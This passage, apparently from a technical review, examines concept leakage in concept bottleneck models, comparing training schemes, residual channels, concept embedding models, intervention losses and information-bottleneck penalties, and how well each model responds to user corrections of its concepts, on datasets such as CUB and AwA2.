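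In a model of this kind, when a user confirms that a bird has black wings, the head may receive a vector that already contains a good guess at the species. Accuracy then rises because of that guess, rather than because of the information about wing colour. Those who want leakage removed see this as a reason not to accept a good intervention curve as proof that the head uses a concept in the way the user understands it.

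### Predicting a concept does not exclude other information

The explanations so far attribute leakage to particular training choices, such as a low λ. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the design itself is at fault. The concept loss trains a value to encode whether the wings are black, but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. In principle, a value could encode the entire photograph and still predict its concept perfectly.

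Training raises I(Z;C), the information that the encoder's value Z carries about the concept C. Leakage depends on I(Z;X|C), the information that Z carries about the input X once the concept is known, and the usual loss has no term for it. The name "bottleneck" is therefore misleading, since the layer is narrow only in the number of values it passes on. Cross-entropy does favour extreme probabilities, which leave less room for other information. But for a concept that is present, logits of 4 and 8 have losses of about 0.018 and 0.0003, so the loss only very weakly pushes the encoder to give the head the same value for every bird with that concept.

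Their measurements support the claim that leakage can occur without an incentive. They withheld some properties of each image from the concept set and measured how much the encoder's values reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the true concepts revealed. On Shapes3D, another version of the coloured-room scenes, the task was to name the object's shape, so orientation was irrelevant. A standard model's values still removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation.

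Their alternative, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the missing term, a penalty for the squared distance between the encoder's value for each yes-or-no concept and a target of +3 when the concept is present or −3 when it is absent. Every black-winged bird should then get a value near +3, with or without an eye ring. Random noise in the values also makes small remaining differences harder for the head to use. To correct a concept, a user can insert the target itself, without a percentile rule, because the head was trained on values near it.

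Almudévar and colleagues tested interventions on CUB, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and AwA2 (photographs of animals). They corrected the concepts with the least certain predictions first and, in a second test, chose concepts at random. In the standard models, error sometimes rose as more concepts were corrected. Minimal models with a weak or moderate penalty improved the most, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected, and they also outperformed two designs that round or sample the concepts before the head. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, the methods gave nearly identical results, as we would expect if leakage caused the differences on the other datasets.

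The CIFAR-10 results fit the explanation less well. The standard model's values removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld properties, and the minimal models' values removed almost as much, between 17.6% and 18.1%. Yet the minimal models responded better to corrections. Part of the advantage may come from inserting a value that the head has seen throughout training, instead of a percentile of the encoder's scores. The experiment changes the penalty, the noise and the inserted value together, so it can't separate their effects.

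### The price of removing leakage

A model without leakage can't use facts that its concepts leave out. The table compares the standard model of Almudévar and colleagues with their minimal model under the strongest penalty. MPI3D is a set of synthetic images that vary in seven controlled properties, such as an object's shape and colour. The column for withheld information gives the reduction in uncertainty described above, for properties that matter to the task.

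| Dataset | Withheld information, standard → minimal | Concept accuracy, standard → minimal | Task accuracy, standard → minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% → 0.0% | 100% → 100% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% → 17.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% → 2.4% | 96.3% → 95.8% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% → 0.7% | 98.1% → 97.6% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

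Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss is not a defect. Concept accuracy hardly changes, so the lost task accuracy must have come from information that the concepts were not supposed to carry. On the first two datasets, the standard model was nearly perfect at a task for which its concepts were almost useless, so anyone who took the concept list as an explanation would have been misled.

A mild penalty avoids most of the drawbacks of a strong one, but it may leave the leakage in place. On Shapes3D, the weakest penalty reduced the withheld information to 2.5%, but task accuracy stayed at 100%, far above the roughly 30% that the concepts support. The head must still have been receiving information about the label that the measure didn't detect, since the measure covers only the withheld properties.

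Adjusting an ordinary soft model doesn't fully remove leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and that values beyond about 10 could harm task learning or make leakage rise again. Even at the minimum, logits leaked more than probabilities. Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when a linear head was too simple for the task, and in 14 of 15 when they removed concepts from the set. They therefore advise developers to train several heads on the true concept values before building anything else. If even a complex head can't reach acceptable accuracy and no further annotations are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model.

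One way around that conclusion is a residual channel, which Almudévar and colleagues suggest as a future extension of their model. This extra value could carry whatever the concepts lack, leaving the labelled values free of leakage. Parisini and colleagues warn that the head may come to rely on such a channel and bypass the concepts, in which case corrections would have little effect. The channel may also fail to prevent leakage, since the labelled values in the three-signs model still leaked after Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled one.

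## The case that leakage can be made harmless

Removing leakage reduces accuracy only slightly when the concepts already determine the label, but greatly when they don't. Espinosa Zarlenga bases his argument on the second case because he thinks it is the normal one. Concept annotations are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Some methods avoid hand annotation by taking their concepts from large pretrained models, but they still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in their developers' own evaluations. The images must therefore contain information about the label that those concept lists miss.

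This missing information is I(Y;X|C), the information the input X provides about the label Y once the true concept values C are known. A developer with an incomplete concept set must either give up the accuracy this information would bring or let it leak to the head. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes, citing user studies, that few people would accept the loss of accuracy. His concern is whether the head still responds properly when someone corrects a concept.

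In *Position*, his slides for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) lists three common complaints about leakage: it spoils corrections, makes models less interpretable, and creates safety risks such as reliance on accidental patterns in the data. He disputes only the first two. In the paper, he also accepts that leakage can severely weaken corrections when inputs differ from the training data.

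### Letting leaked information survive a correction

In the invented bird task, correcting "black wings" erased the information about the eye ring because a single number carried both. A hybrid model can carry the eye ring information separately, in a residual channel that corrections leave unchanged.

However, preserving the leaked information during a correction isn't enough to make the correction useful. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) trained a hybrid model with 1,680 unlabelled values alongside the 112 bird concepts, and correcting the concepts had little effect on its accuracy. The head had probably learned to bypass the concepts, which is the risk Parisini and colleagues warn of.

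Their alternative, the concept embedding model, has no separate channel. It represents each concept by two vectors, ĉ⁺ for "present" and ĉ⁻ for "absent", with 16 numbers each in the experiments on photographs. A small scoring layer reads both vectors and outputs a probability p̂ that the concept is present. The head then receives the mixture

ĉ = p̂ ĉ⁺ + (1 − p̂) ĉ⁻.

A correction sets p̂ to 0 or 1, which selects a vector without changing its contents. The model computes those contents from the photograph, so they can differ between two birds that both have black wings.

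Suppose in the bird task each vector has two numbers. The "present" vector is (1, r) and the "absent" vector is (0, r), where r is 1 for a bird with an eye ring and 0 otherwise. The head outputs "yes" when the mixture's two numbers add up to more than 1.5. A black-winged bird with the ring, photographed in poor light, might get a p̂ of 0.3. The mixture is then (0.3, 1), which adds up to only 1.3, so the head wrongly outputs "no". Correcting the concept gives (1, 1) and the right answer. A black-winged bird without the ring gets (1, 0) after a correction, and the head still outputs "no". This model would classify every bird correctly after a full correction, whereas the accuracy of the model with a single number fell to 60%.

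The architecture does not force the encoder to fill the vectors this way, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues encourage it with random interventions during training. At each step, each concept's p̂ has a 25% chance of being replaced by the true value. When it is replaced, the task loss reaches only the vector that a correction would select, and training fills that vector with useful information. Parisini and colleagues criticise this as alignment leakage.

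The vectors hold information about much more than their own concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the birds with the most similar vectors for "has white wings" tended to belong to the same species. They also trained a model on only 28 of the bird concepts, and a simple linear classifier predicted the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They present these results as signs of a rich, well-organised representation, but critics would call them leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept embedding models may be even less interpretable than standard ones, because their vectors have more room for additional information.

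The extra information raises accuracy when concepts are missing. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues defined 256 classes from eight facial attributes and gave the models only six of them as concepts. The concept embedding model reached 30.6% accuracy, against 25.1% for a soft model and 24.2% for one that rounded its concepts. It also lost little accuracy when a few corrections were deliberately wrong. The researchers suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the task. This limits the harm from users' mistakes, but it also means the head doesn't depend on the concept alone.

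Training with random interventions doesn't help every design. In a standard model, replacing a concept's value removes any information leaked through it, so with an incomplete concept set the head may learn to rely less on each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that this training made standard models respond worse to corrections on CelebA, and slightly better on CUB, where the concepts are complete. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) criticises the method for treating all concepts as equally likely to be corrected and for penalising mistakes equally, however many corrections came before them. It proposes a model that learns which concepts to ask about, and whose training penalises mistakes more heavily after more corrections.

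### The two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. To state them, he splits the representation Ĉᵢ of each concept into C̄ᵢ, the part that a correction changes, and Rᵢ, a residual part that it leaves alone. R stands for all the residual parts together. Sufficiency requires

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C),

so the residual parts must hold everything the image reveals about the label beyond the true concept values. Localisation requires, for each concept,

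I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means "every concept except i". The right-hand side is what the true value of concept i adds about the label for someone who knows all the other true values. The left-hand side is what the correctable part adds for a head that already has everything else. If the correctable part adds far less, the head can get the same information elsewhere, and changing that part may have no effect.

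In the bird task, a residual value that records the eye ring satisfies sufficiency, with 0.36 bits on both sides. A residual value that copies the label also satisfies sufficiency, but the wing value then adds 0 bits, compared with 0.11 bits on the right-hand side, so localisation fails. It should fail, because a head that can read the label from the residual value does not need the wing value.

The formula fits the good case less well. When the residual records only the ring, the wing value adds 0.20 bits instead of 0.11, because wing colour determines the answer for birds with the ring. The two sides of the formula differ even though nothing about the wings has leaked into the residual. This mismatch can arise because the concept says more about the answer when combined with the missing information, which will be common in real tasks.

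Espinosa Zarlenga describes benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for an accurate and correctable model. The conditions concern only the values the head receives, and a hybrid model can satisfy them even if its head does not use the concepts. Verghese and colleagues have since proved that corrections can do great harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds.

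### Training the head on corrected values

The remedy that Espinosa Zarlenga proposes is the intervention loss, the task loss when every concept takes its true value:

L_int = E[L_task(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after a full correction, and E is the average over the data. Training minimises the usual task and concept losses plus λ_int times this loss. The only extra computation is one more run of the head per example, which lengthened training by about 10% for a concept embedding model. Independent training is the limiting case of a very large λ_int, since its head learns only from true concept values.

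He proves that, under two assumptions, minimising this loss maximises the information that sufficiency calls for. He assumes that corrections are localised, so that after a full correction the head receives exactly the true values C and the residual R. He also assumes that the head is well specified, meaning that some setting of its weights gives the true probability of each label for every combination of C and R. When the task loss is cross-entropy, the intervention loss equals

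H(Y|C,R) + D,

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the head's probabilities are from the true ones. A well-specified head can bring D to zero. The remaining term is the uncertainty about the label that C and R leave, which can be rewritten as

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The data determine H(Y|C), so the encoder can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C), the left-hand side of the sufficiency condition. Because the encoder computes R from the image, I(Y;R|C) can't exceed I(Y;X|C), the right-hand side. Maximising it therefore brings the two sides as close together as the encoder allows. In the bird task, the loss can't fall below 0.36 bits without a residual, but it can reach zero if the residual records the ring.

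A standard bottleneck has no residual, so R is empty and the loss can only train the head to interpret true values correctly. In the bird task, this would recover 30 of the 40 points lost after the correction. The proof also assumes that corrections are localised instead of deriving this. Even with a residual, the loss doesn't guarantee that the head will use the concepts, because a residual that copies the label lowers the loss to zero, as does one that records the ring.

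Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training might still produce localisation because of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to settle on simple solutions. Once the head receives the true wing colour in a fixed place, the encoder needs to supply only the missing information. Ignoring that value and encoding wing colour again elsewhere would be more complex, with no benefit. This hypothesis is plausible when a task has many concepts and little information is missing, but it is less clear that it holds in the bird task, where detecting the species directly might be no harder than detecting the ring.

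### Tests with 22 bird concepts

For his main experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 7 randomly chosen groups of bird attributes out of 28, which left 22 concepts. He used an independently trained model as his reference point for minimal leakage.

Several leaky models gained about as much from corrections as this reference model, or more. They included concept embedding models, hybrid models with a small residual channel, and probabilistic concept bottleneck models, which represent each concept by a vector with a measure of uncertainty. Others barely responded to corrections, including a hybrid model with 500 residual values, a jointly trained model that passed logits to the head, and a concept embedding model trained without random interventions. Both groups contain hybrid and concept embedding models, so a path for leakage doesn't by itself determine whether corrections work. The size of the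 residual and how the head is trained also matter.

With all 112 concepts, every leaky model gained from corrections, although the concept embedding model without random interventions gained very little. The worst failures therefore required both leakage and missing concepts.

Adding the intervention loss made all three unresponsive models respond to corrections. Random interventions had not done this for large hybrid models in the earlier work. This difference suggests that random interventions, which Espinosa Zarlenga regards as an approximation to the intervention loss, approximate it only loosely. If each of 22 concepts has a 25% chance of being corrected, all 22 are corrected together in about one in 18 trillion examples, so the head practically never trains on a full correction.

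He looked most closely at the hybrid model with 500 residual values and a λ_int of 5. Before any correction, it classified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for the independent model. Its concept predictions were almost as good, with an average AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected, so its residual values must have been supplying information about the species. The 26-point advantage before correction shows how useful those values are. The intervention loss makes the head respond to the concepts as well.

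To check whether the two models use concepts in the same way, he compared the weights of their linear heads. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights. The hybrid head had 522 inputs, but on average 4.31 of its top five also appeared in the independent model's list. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the intervention loss, the hybrid model shared only 2.01 with the independent model. The pattern held for other list lengths until the lists became too long to distinguish the models from chance.

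This is good evidence that the intervention loss changes how the head uses concepts, but it doesn't show that the residual channel matters little. If each of the 22 concepts had a weight of 1 and each of the 500 residual values had a weight of 0.1, concepts would fill every top-five list, yet the residual weights would total 50, compared with 22 for the concepts.

Another experiment tested whether the intervention loss can create localisation without a concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons near the end of an ordinary network and overwrote them with the true concept values when computing the intervention loss. The head could also use all the other neurons in that layer. After training, correcting the chosen neurons improved the network's accuracy. The neurons' own values predicted the matching concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%, although nothing in training had directly rewarded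 this. This supports his hypothesis, but the localisation is incomplete, since models with a concept loss reach about 94%.

He repeated the main experiments on four more tasks:

- CUB with all 312 of its original attributes, many of them noisy
- CIFAR-10 with 143 automatically generated concepts
- AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 concepts
- SUN, a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and about 20 images in each

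On all four, the intervention loss made leaky models highly correctable if their leaked information survived a correction. But on AwA2, a jointly trained model with this loss and no residual channel was more accurate than the independent model before any correction, then lost accuracy as corrections began to erase the leaked information. On SUN, the residual values could memorise the few training images, so Espinosa Zarlenga also trained versions that randomly switched off 75% of these values at each step to push the head towards the concepts. This precaution suggests that the intervention loss may not be enough when a residual channel can easily learn the label by itself.

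### What the user still cannot see

Even when corrections work, a user can't read the leaked information. In the cancer example of Parisini and colleagues, a model with benign leakage could keep signs of metastases in its residual values. A clinician could then correct the tumour grade without erasing those signs, which answers one of the two complaints in that example. But the concept list still wouldn't include metastases, so if the model encoded the signs incorrectly, the clinician would have no concept to correct.

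Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the problem is the incomplete concept set, since a model without leakage would have the same gaps. At best, that model would explain as much as the leaky one while being far less accurate. He adds that partial explanations are still useful and that experts often give only partial explanations themselves. He also calls most of the interpretability complaints unfalsifiable, because critics rarely give a measurable definition of interpretability. On the usual measures, such as concept accuracy and response to corrections, his hybrid model does about as well as the independent one or better.

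This reply conflates explaining the right answer with explaining the model's decision. The 22 concepts in a leak-free model often aren't enough to explain why a bird belongs to its species, but their values fully account for the model's decision, even when it is wrong. Parisini and colleagues define interpretability in this second sense, where anyone can trace the output to the levels of meaningful concepts. The hybrid model fails that standard whenever its residual values change the decision.

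In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) introduce the Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of a model's decisions that stay the same when its residual channel is cut off from the image. They point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still take much of its information from the residual channel.

The accuracies reported for the hybrid bird model put a rough upper limit on its score. If cutting off the residual channel reduced the model's accuracy to that of the independent model or lower, its accuracy would fall by at least 26 points. At least 26% of its decisions would then change, so its score could be at most 74%.

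Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their residual channels, even on a task where the concepts were complete and the head was flexible enough to use them. So they added a training penalty for decisions that change when the channel is cut off. In a linear-head model trained to judge whether a celebrity looked young, the penalty moved much of the weight from unlabelled values to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also made models respond more strongly to corrections.

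These results suggest that models often use more hidden information than they need, and that developers can remove some of it with little loss of accuracy. But when important concepts are missing, or a linear head can't express the rule that connects the concepts to the label, a stronger penalty reduces accuracy. The developer then has to decide how many of the model's predictions may depend on values the user can neither read nor correct.

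## Do interventions help more when leakage is controlled?

In most direct comparisons, a model whose head can't exploit leakage becomes more accurate than a leaky one after enough corrections, although it often starts out less accurate. Several of the leaky models that Espinosa Zarlenga trained on 22 bird concepts are exceptions. It is also hard to show that leakage causes the difference, because the models usually differ in other ways, including the values the head learned from, the form of its inputs and its size.

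### Independent and joint training

The first evidence came from Koh and colleagues, who used all three training schemes on both of their datasets. The table gives the errors before any correction. For the x-rays, the error is the root mean square error of the predicted grade.

| Training scheme | Knee x-rays, error in grade | Bird photographs, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
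| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

On the x-rays, they corrected one concept after another, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on a separate set of cases. The independent model had the largest error at first but the smallest once all ten concepts were corrected. On the birds, they corrected groups of attributes in random order. Corrections again helped the independent model most, even though the joint model was four percentage points more accurate before any corrections. Poor concept accuracy doesn't explain the joint model's weak response, since it got 3.1% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.4% for the independent model.

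Koh and colleagues attribute the pattern to the values each head was trained on. A correction gives an independent head the kind of input it was trained on, which is true concept values. The other heads were trained on predicted values, which are distributed differently, so we should expect them to do better than the independent head before a correction and worse after it.

This explanation doesn't require leakage. Suppose the answer is "yes" when at least two of three concepts are present. The encoder always identifies the concepts correctly, but it outputs 0.7 (present) or 0.3 (absent) for the first and exactly 1 or 0 for the other two. These outputs carry no extra information, because each corresponds to a single true value. The first concept's outputs lie only 0.2 from the midpoint, compared with 0.5 for the others, so a linear head that gives all three concepts equal influence must weight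 the first 2.5 times as heavily. If a user then changes the first concept from 0.7 to 1, it outweighs the other two combined. When only the first concept is present, this correction changes the head's answer from a correct "no" to an incorrect "yes".

The concept weight λ also affected the result. The main joint x-ray model, trained with a λ of 1, improved when its concepts were corrected. Another, trained with a λ of 0.01, did slightly worse when given the true concept values, and Verghese and colleagues cite it as an example of an ill-conditioned model. Leakage could have caused the larger error, but Koh and colleagues report that this model's concept values matched the true ones less well, so its head may have learned to read concepts encoded differently from the true values.

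In another experiment, Koh and colleagues changed the form of the head's input. The joint bird model took logits and did not gain from corrections. A second version with the same λ took probabilities and did gain, although its error before correction was higher, at 22.4%. Koh and colleagues suspect that the logit model failed to gain partly because of the percentile rule for replacing logits. But Parisini and colleagues later found that probabilities leak less than logits, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from poor replacement values and how much from greater leakage.

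Koh and colleagues also replaced the three-layer head of the x-ray models with a linear one. Accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections became less effective, even in the independent model, whose head can't have learned to rely on leakage. They found no explanation for this.

### Predicting concepts in sequence

Havasi and colleagues wanted to match the accuracy of soft models without their leakage. They give two reasons why hard models are less accurate. The concept set may be incomplete, and the encoder predicts each concept separately, so it ignores which concepts go together. For example, an animal can have fur or scales but not both, yet an encoder that is unsure about a blurred photograph may assign a substantial probability to each. Unlike a hard head, a soft head can learn during training to interpret such combinations.

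To solve the second problem, they use an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in sequence. It predicts the first concept from the image, the second from the image and the first concept, and so on:

p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) · p(c₂|x,c₁) · … · p(c_k|x,c₁,…,c_{k−1}).

The model draws 200 complete sets of binary concept values from these probabilities and averages the head's predictions for them. The hard models in this work therefore sample concept values instead of rounding the probabilities. Their heads learn from the true concept values.

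Havasi and colleagues tested the models on CUB and on hospital records. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which alerts staff to abnormal vital signs. The 22 concepts fully determine the score. For example, severe hypotension (very low blood pressure) adds three points and a mild fever adds one. Since CUB's bird attributes also form a complete set, this comparison tests only the second problem.

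The table gives accuracy before any correction. "All concepts" is the share of cases in which the model predicts every concept correctly, a much stricter measure than average concept accuracy.

| Model | Hospital, all concepts | Hospital, score | Birds, all concepts | Birds, species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
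| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the joint bird model identifies the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but gets the full list of attributes right in only one in a thousand. A single wrong attribute makes the whole list count as wrong, so the model may still get most attributes right.

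Havasi and colleagues plot accuracy as they set more concept groups to their true values. The sequential and joint soft models quickly lost accuracy and still made mistakes after every concept was corrected. The independent soft model and both hard models improved, and the autoregressive model did best on both tasks. Because the true concepts determine the answer in both tasks, the heads of the sequential and joint models must have mapped correct concepts to wrong answers.

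The bird results partly conflict with those of Koh and colleagues, who found that corrections improved both their sequential model and their joint model that took probabilities. Havasi and colleagues prepared the data the same way, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

The autoregressive model also has an advantage that doesn't depend on leakage, because correcting one concept changes its predictions for the others. When a user corrects a set S of concepts, the model fixes those values in every list it draws. It then weights each list by the probability that the encoder gives to the corrected values in that list:

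w = ∏ p(c_j | x, c₁,…,c_{j−1}), with one factor for each concept j in S.

Suppose the autoregressive model's encoder assigns equal probability to two descriptions of a bird: black wings with a hooked beak, or brown wings with a straight beak. If a user confirms that the wings are black, every list of concepts with a straight beak gets a weight of zero, so the model also predicts a hooked beak. An ordinary model's beak prediction would not change. The autoregressive model can therefore gain more from each correction even if neither model leaks.

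The bird comparison has other confounders. The soft models had linear heads and trained for 60 epochs (passes through the data), while the hard models had two-layer heads and trained for 150 or 200. The hospital comparison is cleaner because all the models had two-layer heads of the same size and trained for 20 epochs.

To handle incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues added a residual channel of unlabelled zeros and ones, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for the birds. They trained models on only some of the concept groups. With the residual channel, the hard model matched the accuracy of a soft joint model with the same concepts. Corrections also remained effective. On the hospital task, the correction curves were identical to those of a hard model trained on every concept. On the birds, correcting the first one or two groups helped less, but the models soon caught up.

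The head of this hybrid model learns from true concept values together with residual values computed from the input. Espinosa Zarlenga's intervention loss also trains the head on true concept values. Havasi and colleagues set out to prevent leakage, but the residual values they add to make up for missing concepts give the head extra information. They also train a small network to estimate the residual values from the concepts alone. A user who wants the concepts to explain the whole decision can use these estimates instead, but this makes the model less accurate.

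### Corrections that increase the error

Shin and colleagues compared independent training, sequential training, joint training with logits, and joint training with probabilities. They found that corrections generally helped most after independent training, and they gave the same explanation as Koh and colleagues.

Their main comparison may exaggerate the advantage because they correct concepts in the order expected to reduce the head's uncertainty fastest. On CUB, this order worked worse than a random one for sequential models and for joint models with logits, which puts these models at a disadvantage. Other selection methods may depend less on the training scheme. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* tests several on independent and joint models, both with probabilities as inputs to the head, and describes the joint results as "qualitatively similar".

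The results for the leaky models were much worse on SkinCon, the set of skin-disease images, where the task was to tell benign from malignant cases using 22 concepts. Corrections increased the average error of the sequential model and both kinds of joint model, whichever method Shin and colleagues used to choose which concepts to correct. They tried values of λ from 0.01 to 5 for the joint models, but corrections did not reduce the error at any of these values.

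Before any correction, the joint model with logits already had a low error. After a full correction, the error is about 29%. This is high, because the measure averages the error rates of the two classes and guessing would give 50%. The true concepts therefore don't seem to contain enough information for an accurate diagnosis, at least with the linear head in these experiments, so leakage could lower the models' error considerably.

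Shin and colleagues attribute the result to the characteristics of the dataset and the limited set of concepts. They add that it may correspond to the known problem of leakage, but they did not measure leakage in these models. The test set was small, at 15% of 3,230 images, and one class makes up only 13% of the data, so about 60 images determine half of the reported error. The increase appeared across three training schemes and every selection method, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but all of these results come from the same few images.

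### Information-bottleneck models

More recent work tries to control leakage through the training loss. An information bottleneck is a method for learning representations that retain what is useful for a task and discard the rest. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, apply it to concept values. They train a model to maximise

I(Z;Ĉ) + I(Ĉ;Y) − β I(X;Ĉ),

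where Z stands for the network's internal features and Ĉ for its predicted concept values. The first two terms reward concept values that keep information from the features and predict the label. The last one penalises information about the input X. This penalty is broader than the one Almudévar and colleagues use, because I(X;Ĉ) includes the information about wing colour that a "black wings" value is supposed to carry.

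Galliamov and colleagues added two versions of the penalty, each approximating the formula differently, to several kinds of concept model. They then corrected randomly chosen concept groups on CUB and AwA2. With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily as they corrected more groups. Without it, standard soft joint models had pronounced dips in accuracy midway through the corrections, which the researchers attribute to leakage. Hard models started far below the penalised ones and improved slowly over the first few corrections, especially on AwA2, but reached high accuracy once most groups were correct.

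The penalty also reduced the Oracle Impurity Score, an earlier leakage measure that Parisini and colleagues used for comparison, from 4.69 to about 2.0 for the soft joint model on CUB. But the score barely distinguishes soft models from hard ones, since an independently trained hard model scored 3.77 without the penalty. Parisini and colleagues also found that it predicted failures after a full correction poorly on CUB. The model from *Learning to Receive Help* had the highest score, 8.74, but also one of the highest accuracies before correction.

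A more serious problem is that the penalty did not have its intended effect on the soft joint model. Galliamov and colleagues found that I(X;Ĉ), the total information the predicted concepts carry about the input, was higher with the penalty than without it. They suggest that the standard model discards useful information along with the rest, while the penalised model keeps more of what matters for the task. This may be true, but the steadier curve can't come from a reduction in I(X;Ĉ), because the penalty increased it.

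Raising the penalty's strength, β, from 0.1 to 0.9 also made little difference. The soft joint model's accuracy on CUB before correction stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%. The penalised models also have two extra small layers and add random noise to the concept values. As in the experiments of Almudévar and colleagues, the noise may account for some of the improvement, because a head trained on noisy values may be less sensitive to the change a correction makes.

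### How the measure changes the ranking

Whether a model is judged to respond well to corrections also depends on how researchers summarise its curve. Suppose four models each have four concept groups. The table gives their accuracy in percent as a user corrects the groups one by one. The last column averages the accuracies after one, two, three and four corrections, which is a simple form of the area under the curve.

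| Model | No correction | 1 group | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups | Gain | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 86 | 89 | 91 | **92** | 10 | **89.5** |
| B | 70 | 74 | 80 | 88 | **96** | 26 | 84.5 |
| C | 50 | 58 | 68 | 78 | 88 | **38** | 73.0 |
| D | 82 | 70 | 65 | 75 | 92 | 10 | 75.5 |

Model C has the largest gain but is less accurate than models A and B at every point. B has the highest final accuracy, and A has the highest mean accuracy. A is the best choice for someone who will correct only one group, and B is the best choice for someone who will correct all of them. Model D has the same gain and final accuracy as A, even though its accuracy drops by 17 points partway through.

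Galliamov and colleagues use two such summaries. The first is the mean in the last column. The second, which they call normalised, averages the changes in accuracy from one correction to the next. If Aᵢ is the accuracy after i of n corrections, the intermediate values cancel:

(1/n) Σ (Aᵢ − Aᵢ₋₁) = (Aₙ − A₀)/n.

This is the intervention gain divided by the number of groups, so it can't detect a dip in the middle of the curve.

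The two measures rank the models differently in the paper's own results. When 64 of the 112 bird concepts were replaced with random ones, the standard soft joint model had the highest mean (32.1, compared with 30.5 and 29.3 for the two penalised versions) but the smallest normalised gain (0.0003, compared with 0.0985 and 0.0513).

These figures are hard to interpret. With all the original bird concepts, the penalised models had means of 65.6 and 64.6, but models of the same kind reached about 73% accuracy without any correction. The mean of a steadily rising curve can't be lower than its starting point, so the figures may come from different training runs or use a different scale.

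A model can gain more from interventions because it starts with a higher error, as Shin and colleagues' comparison of soft and hard concepts shows. They took the same trained models and changed only whether the head received soft or hard concept values at test time. Hard values usually gave a higher error at first, but the gap closed quickly when the researchers corrected the least certain concepts first. The hard version therefore gains more, but after a full correction it must have the same error as the soft version, because the head receives the same zeros and ones.

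A low starting point can't explain all of the earlier results. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues' independent model started only 0.017 behind the joint one and finished ahead of it. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model started within a point of the best soft model on the birds and ahead of every soft model on the hospital task. It did best after corrections on both. Parisini and colleagues' intervention score avoids the problem of different starting points by using only the accuracy after a full correction, so it doesn't capture any drops in accuracy along the way.

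### Separating leakage from other differences

Comparing independent and sequential training is the most informative about leakage, because both schemes train the encoder in the same way. The predicted concept values therefore leak equally in both models, and only the values used to train the head differ. In the hospital task of Havasi and colleagues, the two soft models also had the same training time, concept accuracy and type of head, yet corrections improved the independent model and harmed the sequential one.

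Training the head on true values prevented the harm without removing any leakage from the encoder, so leakage in the encoder's values is not enough to spoil corrections. The harm depends on what the head learned from those values. This is good evidence for independent training when the concept set is complete, but it is also compatible with the view that training can make leakage harmless. It doesn't show that leakage caused the harm, since a difference in scale can also make a head predict wrongly from true values, as in the example with three concepts.

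A direct test of leakage would have to change the amount of extra information in the concept values and nothing else, including the size of the head. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) developed a method that controls for the head's size. The head is a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions about the concepts. They first train the tree on true concept values. For each final group, or leaf, they then check whether the soft values of the concepts already used to reach it can divide the cases further.

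The additional branches must keep the same minimum number of cases per leaf as the original tree, so any new split must come from extra information in the soft values rather than a looser size limit. The reduction in uncertainty about the label measures this leakage. If a leaf contains equal numbers of two labels, its uncertainty is 1 bit, and a soft value that separates them perfectly has leaked 1 bit.

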